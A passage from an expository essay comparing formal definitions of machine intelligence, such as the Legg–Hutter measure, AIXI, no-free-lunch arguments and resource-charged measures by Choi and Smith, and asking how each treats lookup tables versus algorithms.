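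This is a sensible repair, and Hibbard acknowledges that it biases the measure towards worlds like ours. But whoever designs the programming language strongly influences the weights. Hibbard calls it a candidate basis for a measure and doesn't test any agents on it. He later published the theorem in a journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

### Problems with something in common

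Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* traces the no-free-lunch theorems to an older fact about information. For most pairs of symbol strings, the shortest program that produces the second string is about the same length whether or not it gets the first as input. If the strings are solutions to two problems, solving one usually doesn't help with the other. Experience is therefore unlikely to help a learner much when its tasks are picked at random.

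Schmidhuber replies that people don't pick tasks at random. Teachers set sequences of increasingly hard exercises with similar solutions, engineers try to beat their last design, and almost all of computer science concentrates on a few unusual families of problems with regularities to exploit.

He also points out that equal weights are impossible over infinitely many things. This is a serious problem for a measure that covers every expressible task, since there are infinitely many finite texts. Equal weights add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. An evaluator can use a finite set instead, such as all the answer keys for a fixed number of inputs, but then the no-free-lunch theorems apply.

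Schmidhuber's experiment shows how much a related task can help. His program searches for other programs that solve a task, and it can reuse code from earlier solutions. He wanted it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 30 disks need more than a billion. Starting from scratch, the program couldn't get past three disks within a reasonable time, which Schmidhuber put at a week. He then trained it on an easier task, writing a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s, which it solved in about 0.3 days. Within another two or three days it found a general solution to the puzzle and solved every case up to 30 disks, partly by making instructions from the earlier solution more likely in its search.

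That is a large improvement from a single earlier lesson, but Schmidhuber chose the lesson. He also made the instructions specific to each task easier for the search to reach, and he acknowledges that this built in a substantial bias. He warns that a badly chosen lesson can add more time than it saves.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, want a single bias that can be used for every subject. They restate the no free lunch theorem for any number of possible answers. With $|Y|$ answers and equal weights, every algorithm is wrong on a share $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$ of the unseen inputs, which is 1/2 for two answers and 9/10 for ten. They also observe that, under equal weights, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

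They propose giving more weight to problems with a low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce the answers. A short program can produce a million 1s in a row, but almost certainly not the record of a million coin tosses. They call the bias universal because it favours structure over randomness without preferring one kind of structure to another. It gives little weight to patternless problems, which they think are no more interesting to predict than coin tosses.

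Under these weights, some algorithm provably does better than chance. Suppose the learner has seen the answers to all but a fixed number of inputs. If every answer so far is "yes", it guesses "yes" for the rest. Otherwise it guesses all "yes" or all "no", whichever has the lower expected error, which is never more than 1/2. The answer key consisting entirely of "yes" is so easy to describe that its weight stays above some fixed amount however many inputs there are. The keys that differ from it only among the last few inputs have weights that shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner therefore gains on the all-"yes" key and loses almost nothing on the keys that nearly match it, so its average error falls below 1/2.

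Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, since "below 1/2" could mean only just below. They add that even with their weights, the best algorithm will probably do badly unless it also gets good training examples. Wolpert objects that they have simply assumed one particular distribution, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right, but every weighting assumes a distribution, including equal weight, and theirs at least favors tasks with patterns that can be learned. It is doubtful that their bias is as universal as they claim, because the length of a shortest program depends on the machine that runs it.

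Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accept that intelligence applies only to worlds with some regularity. They add that an algorithm that relies on more regularities can be more efficient on problems that have them, but is also more likely to encounter a world that lacks them.

### Adapting quickly to important tasks

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the goal of covering every task. They argue that human generality is an illusion because people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and don't notice the ones they can't do. They write that Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess by the standard of modern computers.

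Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what brains could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what brains can do with the resources they have.

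Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a goal. A system with it could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Their metric is how fast a system acquires new skills, so it is a cost-based measure, close to the cost to reach a standard.

They use the no-free-lunch theorems to reject definitions of intelligence that cover every computable task. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorems don't take energy or computing time into account. The theorems pose as much of a problem for measures of learning speed as for measures of performance. In the three-input world, with all tasks weighted equally, every learner that stores its examples improves by the same amount per example, however fast it seems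 on any one key. If their measure can distinguish learners by how well they generalize, that is because it excludes the useless tasks, and switching from performance to adaptation would not have been enough.

So it matters a great deal who decides which tasks are useful. The paper applies the test of usefulness inconsistently. Its abstract requires superhuman learning at anything *important* that people can do, while the formal definition includes any task humans can do and tests only the other tasks for usefulness. Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined usefulness or importance precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria, and say their argument is largely independent of the choice.

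The choice of which tasks are important affects the score, though it may be independent of the case against generality. If one evaluator counts only the four keys with at least two "yes" answers as important, the yes-guesser needs 1.5 examples on average to reach zero errors, and the no-guesser needs 2.75. If another evaluator picks the four keys with at least two "no" answers, the numbers swap. Real disagreements about importance would be harder to spot but could have the same effect. An evaluator who goes by economic value will favour systems that quickly learn what people with money want done, and one who goes by societal agreement has to decide whose agreement counts.

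## Simpler tasks given more weight: the Legg–Hutter measure

The designer of a measure that includes every expressible task doesn't have to choose which tasks to include, but still has to weight them. We can list the finite texts of a language from shortest to longest, with texts of equal length in alphabetical order, so every expressible task has a place on an endless list. As Schmidhuber pointed out, the weights on such a list can't all be equal. If they sum to one, at most 100 tasks can have a weight of 1 percent or more, and at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more. The designer therefore has to choose which tasks count far more than others.

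Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the most weight to the tasks that are simplest to describe.

### The formula

An environment gives an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats indefinitely. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. Nobody tells the agent whether they are fair, so it has to work that out as it plays. An environment is a task because it contains a problem and a rule for scoring responses.

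The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a program can generate. Random environments qualify if a program can compute their probabilities. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The weights add up to at most one because no valid program for the reference machine begins with another complete program.

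Total reward needs a limit, or an agent could collect an infinite amount. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time. Legg and Hutter object that this builds in a planning horizon. If each step counts 95 percent as much as the one before, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They instead require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. In the coin game, a correct guess in round $k$ could earn a reward of $2^{-k}$, and an agent that always guesses one head would then expect a total of 1/2.

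It may seem odd to expect a universe to obey such a limit. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), answers that a universe has no rewards of its own, so the limit applies to whatever system interprets events as good or bad for the agent. That seems right, but the limit doesn't remove the preference for early rewards, because an endless series of rewards can add up to 1 only if the later ones become tiny.

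We can compare this measure with the earlier cases by defining the cost of an environment as $1-V_\mu^\pi$, so that an agent with a higher score has a lower weighted average cost. This is an error cost, and the measure ignores the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this omission by imagining a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. They argue that we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. However, they point out that the measure rewards learning from few examples, because a quick learner gets rewards sooner. In this respect it resembles the total cost over a learning period, formula (c), more than a rate of improvement.

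AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, giving each one a starting probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adjusting those probabilities as observations and rewards arrive. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can do this, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

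AIXI gets the highest score by design. The measure gives environments the same weights that AIXI does before it has observed anything, and *Universal Intelligence* explains that the formula derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent gets the maximum score if and only if its decisions are the best possible under initial beliefs that match the measure's weights.

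### A finite table that nearly matches AIXI

No agent can have zero cost on this measure. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives the maximum, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. "Perfectly intelligent" can then only mean scoring as high as AIXI. A finite lookup table can't match AIXI's score, but it can come arbitrarily close.

An agent doesn't even need a table to do well in a single environment. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that if an environment has no randomness, we can record a clever agent's actions and replay them. The replay earns the same total reward, even though it ignores every observation and reward along the way. He concludes that no single environment can serve as a measure of intelligence.

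A table that stores an action for every possible history can do the same for many environments at once. Suppose we want it to score within 0.01 of AIXI. A finite set of environments holds all but 0.005 of the total weight. Since the total reward in any environment is at most 1, doing badly in every environment outside this set lowers the table's score by at most 0.005. In each environment in the set, AIXI's expected total reward is finite, so after some step the expected reward still to come is less than 0.005. The table stores AIXI's action for every history up to the latest of these steps, and after that it can take any action. It loses less than 0.005 in the set, because the weights add up to no more than 1, and so less than 0.01 altogether. The same argument works for any margin above zero.

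Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure with discounted rewards, where the argument is shorter. Two agents that act identically for the first $k$ steps can differ in score by at most the share of the total discount that falls after step $k$.

Suppose each step brings one of two possible observations, with the reward counted as part of the observation, and the agent moves first. As in the three-input world, the number of possible histories starts at one and doubles with each step, so a table for 20 steps needs

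$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{19}=2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$$

entries. It can leave out histories that include actions it would never take. If there are only two possible actions, each entry takes one bit and the whole table fits into about 131 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If the environment moves first, as in Legg and Hutter's original version, the table needs 2,097,150 entries.

How close a 20-step table comes to AIXI's score depends on the discount. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, everything after step 20 is worth less than a millionth of the total, and the table scores within a millionth of AIXI. If each counts 95 percent as much, about 36 percent of the total comes after step 20. Reducing that to 1 percent takes 90 steps and about $1.2\times10^{27}$ entries, so a table that exists in theory may be far too large to build.

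No program can compute AIXI's action for every history, however long, but a program can contain any finite table of those actions, with all the entries written into it. The halting problem is similar. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet a correct list of answers exists for any thousand particular programs. The proof shows that the table exists, but not how to fill it in.

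Legg and Hutter discuss Block's machine and say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers", as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This position is consistent with a definition based on behaviour, but it is less convincing for the 20-step table, which may repeat one action forever from step 21 on. That table scores well partly because what happens after step 20 has almost no effect on the score.

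### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the machine that runs the programs. One universal machine can simulate another with the help of a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of the translator. That change is small compared with the length of a long program, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they don't prove it.

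Hibbard showed that, for any environment we choose, we can build a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" produces the chosen environment. Every program that starts with between 1 and 20 zeros followed by a 1 runs forever without producing anything. Programs for all other environments must start with 21 zeros, followed by whatever an ordinary machine would need. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, while all the others together have less than a millionth. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than a millionth.

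Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue should score below a very basic learner, one that records which actions led to rewards and usually repeats the best of them, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Suppose Deep Blue earns 0.9 in the chess environment and the basic learner earns 0.1. If the reference machine is built around chess, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner barely more than 0.05. If the environment the machine is built around contains no randomness, an agent that replays AIXI's actions there and ignores all input also scores within a millionth of the maximum. Hibbard concludes that the reference machine must be constrained for the measure to be unbiased.

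Leike and Hutter keep AIXI unchanged and build a machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that policy.

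The choice of machine matters more for acting than for predicting. When a learner based on Kolmogorov complexity predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, and the learner recovers from them. But an agent that acts may never recover from a single bad choice, and its wrong beliefs may keep it from ever trying the actions that would correct them.

One of Leike and Hutter's machines gives every agent the same score, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, when agents have two possible actions and only their first $m$ steps count. Legg and Hutter had said that those theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't give all environments equal weight. On this machine, though, every program starts with $m$ extra bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse before they reach the environment. All $2^m$ patterns of reversal are equally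 long, so they have equal weight, and whatever the agent does, the environment receives every sequence of actions equally often.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and their results leave open whether an ordinary machine would give silly scores. But the results do show that the formula is incomplete until someone specifies the machine, and nobody has found a neutral way to do that. One proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The rule also might not exclude much. Ordinary programs need only ten extra bits to run on a machine that keeps AIXI to a chosen policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum. The translator in the other direction is longer, but part of its length depends on how complicated the policy is, and that part is short for a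 policy as simple as "do nothing".

### A few simple environments decide the score

Alexander complains that even on a reasonable machine, environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine nearly the whole score. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, but up to $2^{100}$ different strings have that length, so this still leaves room for a great many environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) roughly estimate that just the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95 percent of the weight, so an agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but careless with simple ones would score badly. Many simple environments also reveal nothing about an agent, such as one that always gives the same observation and reward.

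Hibbard also notes that the weights for environments and the timing of rewards can combine so that a lucky early action in a simple environment may count for more than good decisions in a very difficult one. He questions whether short programs deserve more weight at all. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but the programs in this measure are problems to be solved rather than explanations. Longer programs tend to be harder problems, which arguably should count for more. But Hibbard accepts that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero anyway.

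The lower limit on program length in his alternative measure would exclude the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear where to set such a limit, that weak agents need simple environments to show any ability, and that agents usually need more time in complex ones. They also mention weights that shrink much more slowly. These would spread the score over more environments, but a finite number would still determine all but a small part of it.

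Alexander avoids weights by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, every voting rule for finitely many voters that meets certain basic conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, a rule can avoid this by specifying in advance which sets of environments win, and no finite set of environments need ever decide the result. The severe drawback is that nobody can write such a rule down, although mathematicians can prove that such rules exist. There are also many of them, so someone still has to choose one.

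The rules rank agents without scoring them, which may not matter much. Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a version of the Legg–Hutter measure in which certain agents all score 0 even though some of them, in a certain sense, outperform others.

Legg and Hutter defend their weights by considering an agent that doesn't know its environment. Many explanations will usually fit what the agent has seen, and it needs some way to choose between them. Intelligence tests already reward people for choosing the simplest. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. A measure that gives simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for making the same choice. This also at least partly answers Hibbard's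 point about questions and answers, because the agent's answer is a guess about which environment it faces.

Some bias is unavoidable when the list of environments is infinite, and a bias towards simple environments is easier to defend than most. An agent that did well under this bias would be able to find and use patterns, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. But Occam's razor doesn't determine which environments are simple, and on Hibbard's machine the simplest environment is whichever one its builder chose.

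## Measures that charge for storage and computation

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalize storage or computing time, so a gigantic table of stored answers can score almost as well as AIXI. If a measure penalized both, no table could get a perfect score, because its answers take up storage. Whether a table would then score lower than other systems depends on how heavily the measure penalizes storage and how many answers the table has to hold.

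### Optimization per unit of resource

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. He measures optimization by how rare equally good results are:

$$\text{bits of optimization}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

If only one in a thousand possible bridge designs is as good as an engineer's, the engineer has achieved about 10 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky divides this number by the resources used, because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as people. He thinks human engineers with 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce far better things than biology has.

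A commenter called Toby pointed out that a rarer result isn't always harder to produce. His example was the task of writing ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Writing a pleasant song as an audio file of the same length counts for less, since far more files qualify, yet it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. It would be harder than the song for a system that submitted random guesses and learned only whether they passed.

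Dividing by storage does lower a table's score here. A table that holds the whole string needs ten million bits of storage and achieves about one bit of optimization per bit stored. A thousand-bit program could write the same string and achieve about 10,000 bits of optimization per bit stored.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive. Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Blind guessing finds a one-in-$2^{40}$ result after about 1.1 trillion tries on average, so if a guess takes one operation, the first mind may be doing no better than chance. Two trillion guesses would typically reach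 only about 41 bits, far fewer than the second mind's 80.

Hanson wanted a production function instead, an economist's description of how output on a task depends on each input. An evaluator could then ask how much output rises with a little more of one input. This would separate a table from an algorithm quite well, since extra computing time adds nothing to a finished table but lets a multiplication program handle longer numbers. But Hanson recognized that a general measure would also require combining many different tasks into a few totals, doing the same for the inputs, and deciding which features count as intelligence. He thought this was hard to do for people and even harder for every possible system.

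Economists usually use market prices to combine unlike things into one total. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that we can't use an economy's own prices to measure how smart the economy is. We also can't infer the relative value of two resources just from how a system trades one for the other. If a mind gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, a unit of memory may be worth twice as much as a unit of processor time, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

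He eventually calls the division "handwaving" and says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is easier to defend than the ratio, but it still doesn't rank a table below an algorithm. The two are unranked because a table uses a lot of storage and very little time, while an algorithm does the reverse.

### Independent outputs per bit

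A measure that charges for storage alone avoids having to combine unlike resources. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes

$$\mathcal I(S)=\frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

$C(S)$ is the system's description length, the number of bits in its program and stored data. $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the shortest description of the other. This condition stops a system from scoring well by producing endless variations. A pseudo-random number generator can print numbers forever, but each one determines the next, so Choi counts them as a single output.

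A table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each scores $(\log_2 m)/(mb)$. Doubling the number of entries doubles the denominator but adds only 1 to the numerator, so the score tends to zero as the table grows. A table of the 81 products of the digits 1 to 9, at about 7 bits each, takes 567 bits and scores 0.011. A table of all products up to 99 × 99 has 9,801 entries of about 14 bits and scores roughly 0.0001.

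Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits turns the one-digit table into the multiplication method taught in schools, which takes 667 bits in total and works for numbers of any length. There are about $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, so the method's score is about $6.6n/667$. This is 0.1 for ten-digit numbers and 1.0 for hundred-digit numbers, and it grows without limit. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its description length stays fixed while its score grows in this way.

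This standard has some odd consequences. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers gives the same answers as an adding program, but longer numbers need a bigger circuit. The ratio for a series of such circuits therefore stays bounded, and Choi concludes that none of them knows addition. Storing intermediate results also lowers a system's score, so a child who memorizes the multiplication table becomes less intelligent per bit by this measure, despite multiplying faster.

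For a program, $C$ includes only what is there before the program starts running, so it excludes computing time and working memory. Two programs of equal length get the same score even if one takes a second to multiply and the other takes a billion years.

### What counts as an output

Choi contains two errors, neither of which changes its conclusion about tables. For a table of 10,000 entries that takes 70,000 bits, Choi gives a score of 0.00005, but $\log_2(10{,}000)/70{,}000$ is about 0.00019. Choi's summary of different systems also lists $\log_2 N$ for a table of $n$ entries as growing in proportion to $n$. If that were right, the table's score would stay constant rather than tend to zero, because its storage also grows in proportion to $n$. The correct entry is $\log_2 n$, which Choi uses elsewhere.

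A bigger problem is that Choi counts outputs inconsistently. The definition counts independent outputs, but the multiplication examples count pairs of inputs. The 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9 give only 36 different products, since 12, for example, is 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2. Counting different products instead of pairs lowers the small table's score from 0.011 to 0.009. Choi does count outputs for an XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The gate has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, which gives it a score of 0.25. Counting its four input pairs instead would double the score to 0.5.

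The multiplication algorithm's growth remains after this correction. Multiplying every $n$-digit number by the same number already gives $9\times10^{n-1}$ different products, so $\log_2 N$ rises by at least 3.3 for each extra digit.

The claim that a multiplication algorithm's intelligence grows without bound depends on treating outputs as either fully independent or not independent at all. Most outputs are partly related, so Choi also considers a more realistic, graded version of independence. Under that version, all products of long numbers are recombinations of about a hundred stored facts, and the algorithm's score levels off at a constant. A growing table's score still tends to zero, so the measure still separates calculating from memorizing.

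Choi also says that the formula makes no reference to correctness. Without an error cost, a program that merely repeats the two numbers it receives can score higher than one that multiplies them. If the repeating program takes 100 bits and the numbers have 100 digits each, it scores about 6.6, against 1.0 for the multiplying program. Choi answers that a system with wrong outputs can still be a powerful generalizer, and that whether the outputs are right is a separate question. But an evaluator who cares about tasks has to ask that question first.

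### Does a finite rulebook need an algorithm?

Choi uses arithmetic to answer an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that neither the man nor the whole system understands Chinese. Choi points out that Chinese can name any whole number, so it can express infinitely many multiplication questions. A table of the answers would therefore need infinite storage. A finite rulebook that answers every question must instead use an algorithm that works on inputs it doesn't list.

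This argument is valid, and unlike Shieber's it doesn't depend on how much the universe can store. But it requires the rulebook to handle all of arithmetic. Searle's room only has to pass a test of limited length, and a finite table is enough for that, as it is for Block's machine.

Choi has two replies for finite domains. The first is the familiar point that a table for conversation would be too large to build. The second is that a table of sums can't answer questions about products, or questions that mix arithmetic with geography. The second reply is true of a table that omits those questions, but Block's table includes every conversation that fits into the hour.

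Charging for size doesn't favor the algorithm if the tasks are just the 81 one-digit products. The table scores 0.0112 and the algorithm 0.0095, because the algorithm contains the same table plus 100 bits of rules that it never needs for these tasks. With products up to 99 × 99, the algorithm scores about 0.02, roughly 200 times as much as a table covering that range. With $n$ fixed at one digit, there is no growth to compare, so an evaluator has only the scores. Choi would say that the one-digit table still doesn't *know* multiplication because it can't multiply larger numbers, but this task set doesn't include any.

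### Smith's ever-improving program

The mathematician Warren Smith (2006) adds a charge for time. *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* describes a test in which an automatic problem generator produces an endless series of problems and an automatic checker scores each answer. The test-taker doesn't know how the generator works and has to learn from experience what earns points. It can send the checker as many trial answers as it likes, but only its last answer to each problem counts. Its result is its total score at a given time.

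Both parts must run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This restricts the test to problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, roughly the class NP. For example, a computer can check the factors of a large number with one multiplication, even though finding them may take a very long time. In one of Smith's examples, the generator scrambles a Rubik's cube with $D$ random moves, and an answer that restores the cube in $M$ moves scores $12D/(1+M)$, rounded up. For a cube scrambled with nine moves, a nine-move solution scores 11 and a 26-move solution scores 4.

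The restriction leaves out composing a good tune, because only people can judge the result. It also leaves out many ordinary IQ questions. More than one continuation fits a short number sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and Smith argues that there is a right answer only if a short program generates the sequence and enough terms are given to rule out the alternatives.

Smith considers one system more intelligent than another if, as time goes to infinity, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. He thinks final competence matters, not initial competence. A lookup table's perfect start therefore doesn't count in the long run, and a finite table eventually runs out of entries if the problems keep changing. Smith dismisses Block's machine because it wouldn't fit into the universe, and he requires an intelligence to work in roughly polynomial time and space. However, his formal definition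 lets any entity take the test. The score depends on how much the entity has earned by a given moment, so slowness can lower it, but the definition doesn't limit storage.

Smith's main theorem describes a program that eventually does at least as well as any polynomial-time competitor on every test. The program runs through all possible polynomial-time programs in turn, using a step counter to stop each one when its time runs out. It calculates how well each would have done on the problems so far, and answers new problems with the best one it has found. It can spend half its time on this and the other half looking for a better one. It eventually reaches any given competitor, or a program at least as good, and from then on does at least as well as that competitor, using at most a constant factor more time and memory that grows at most in proportion to time.

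Nearly all the difficulty lies in the size of the constant. The master program may have to go through about $2^\ell$ candidates to find a competitor whose code is $\ell$ bits long, which is about $6\times10^{200}$ candidates for Choi's 667-bit multiplication method. A computer that had tested a trillion candidates a second since the Big Bang would have finished only the programs of up to about 97 bits, or 12 typed characters.

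Smith says that the obvious versions of his program are useless in practice because of "enormous constants of inefficiency". He also argues that no cleverer search can avoid the problem in the worst case. Recovering the $N$-bit secret key of a cipher like AES, a standard way of encrypting data, amounts to finding an unknown program from examples of what it does, and cryptographers widely believe that this takes about $2^N$ steps.

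The theorem is correct but does little to distinguish a clever learner from a hopelessly slow one. Someone who learns to solve the cube in a month gets no lasting credit, because the effect of any finite delay disappears as time goes to infinity. The master program is also short, so it would score very highly on Choi's measure, which ignores running time.

Smith's definition doesn't entirely exclude tables either. He allows the Rubik's cube because he considers its number of problems "effectively infinite", but the cube has only about $4.3\times10^{19}$ positions. A table of the best next move for each position would take up about 27 million terabytes, at 5 bits per entry. Such a table would be impractical but physically possible, and no system could find shorter solutions. Polynomial limits don't exclude it, because they restrict how fast storage grows with problem size, and the cube's size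 is fixed.

### Adding up data, energy and time

Smith's definition and Choi's each charge for only one resource. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, charge for four. Their paper is about agency in living things, and one of the measures they suggest is viability-corrected skill acquisition. In simplified notation, it is

$$\frac{\bar V\,\Delta S}{C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{energy}}+C_{\text{development}}+C_{\text{time}}}$$

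$\Delta S$ is how much the system's skill improves, and $\bar V$ is the system's average viability, meaning how well it stays within the conditions it needs to keep going. The denominator is the total cost of the improvement.

A finished table scores zero because it doesn't improve, just as it did for the fall in errors per example. A table that starts empty and copies in answers does improve, though. We can compare it with a learner that works out a general rule from fewer examples but uses more energy to do so. Suppose both reach the same skill, have the same viability, and have these invented costs:

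| Cost | Table that fills up | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 9 kilobytes | 2 kilobytes |
| Energy | 1 kilojoule | 5 kilojoules |
| Development | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Sum with energy in kilojoules | 12 | 9 |
| Sum with energy in joules | 1,011 | 5,004 |

With both systems unchanged, the rule learner wins if the evaluator measures energy in kilojoules, but the table wins by a factor of about five if the evaluator uses joules.

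López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against adding unlike units without normalizing them first, and they call for a reference baseline for each cost and weights that add up to one. Dividing each cost by a baseline in the same unit makes the choice between joules and kilojoules irrelevant, but somebody has to choose the baselines. With equal weights and baselines of 10 kilobytes and 10 kilojoules, data and energy come to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 for the table and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for the rule learner, which wins. With an energy baseline of 1 kilojoule, they come to 1.9 and 5.2, and the table wins. The baselines act as prices, so Hanson's problem of how to combine the inputs remains.

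For storage and computing time alone, there is a less arbitrary exchange rate. It comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, which Smith also describes. The method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. If that program needs $t$ steps, it finishes after about $2^\ell t$ steps overall. The logarithm of this number is

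$$\log_2(2^\ell t)=\ell+\log_2 t$$

One more bit of program therefore adds as much to the total as doubling the running time. Measuring time in different units adds the same amount to every program's total, so it can't change the ranking. The table of products up to 99 × 99 has a total of about 137,000, while the 667-bit algorithm would have a total of about 687 even if it took a million steps. For one-digit products, the table again has the lower total, at 567 plus a few for running time.

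This rate measures how hard a program is to find by blind search, so it is reasonable for somebody who has to discover the program, but not for somebody who already has it and pays for the memory and electricity.

### Small tables on small task sets

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) uses Levin's idea to measure tasks instead of systems. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps used in trying and checking candidates. The evaluator has to say what counts as acceptable, because difficulty makes no sense without some standard.

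Difficulty also makes little sense for a single question, because a system that will only ever be given that question can just store the answer. Putting the letters *gabcdef* into alphabetical order seems easier than sorting *gdaefcb*, since *gabcdef* has only one letter out of place, but the stored answer would be the same for both. Hernández-Orallo therefore judges the difficulty of a question relative to a task with a large or infinite number of questions.

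He recommends testing systems in the same way, with several trials and questions drawn at random from a large set, so that memorizing answers doesn't work. The evaluator then only needs to know whether the system acts correctly in time, not how long its program is or how many steps it takes. This is much more practical than charging for storage, especially for people and animals, whose storage nobody knows how to measure. A table that holds only some of the answers can be detected from its errors. A complete table still passes, and a storage charge could make a difference in that case.

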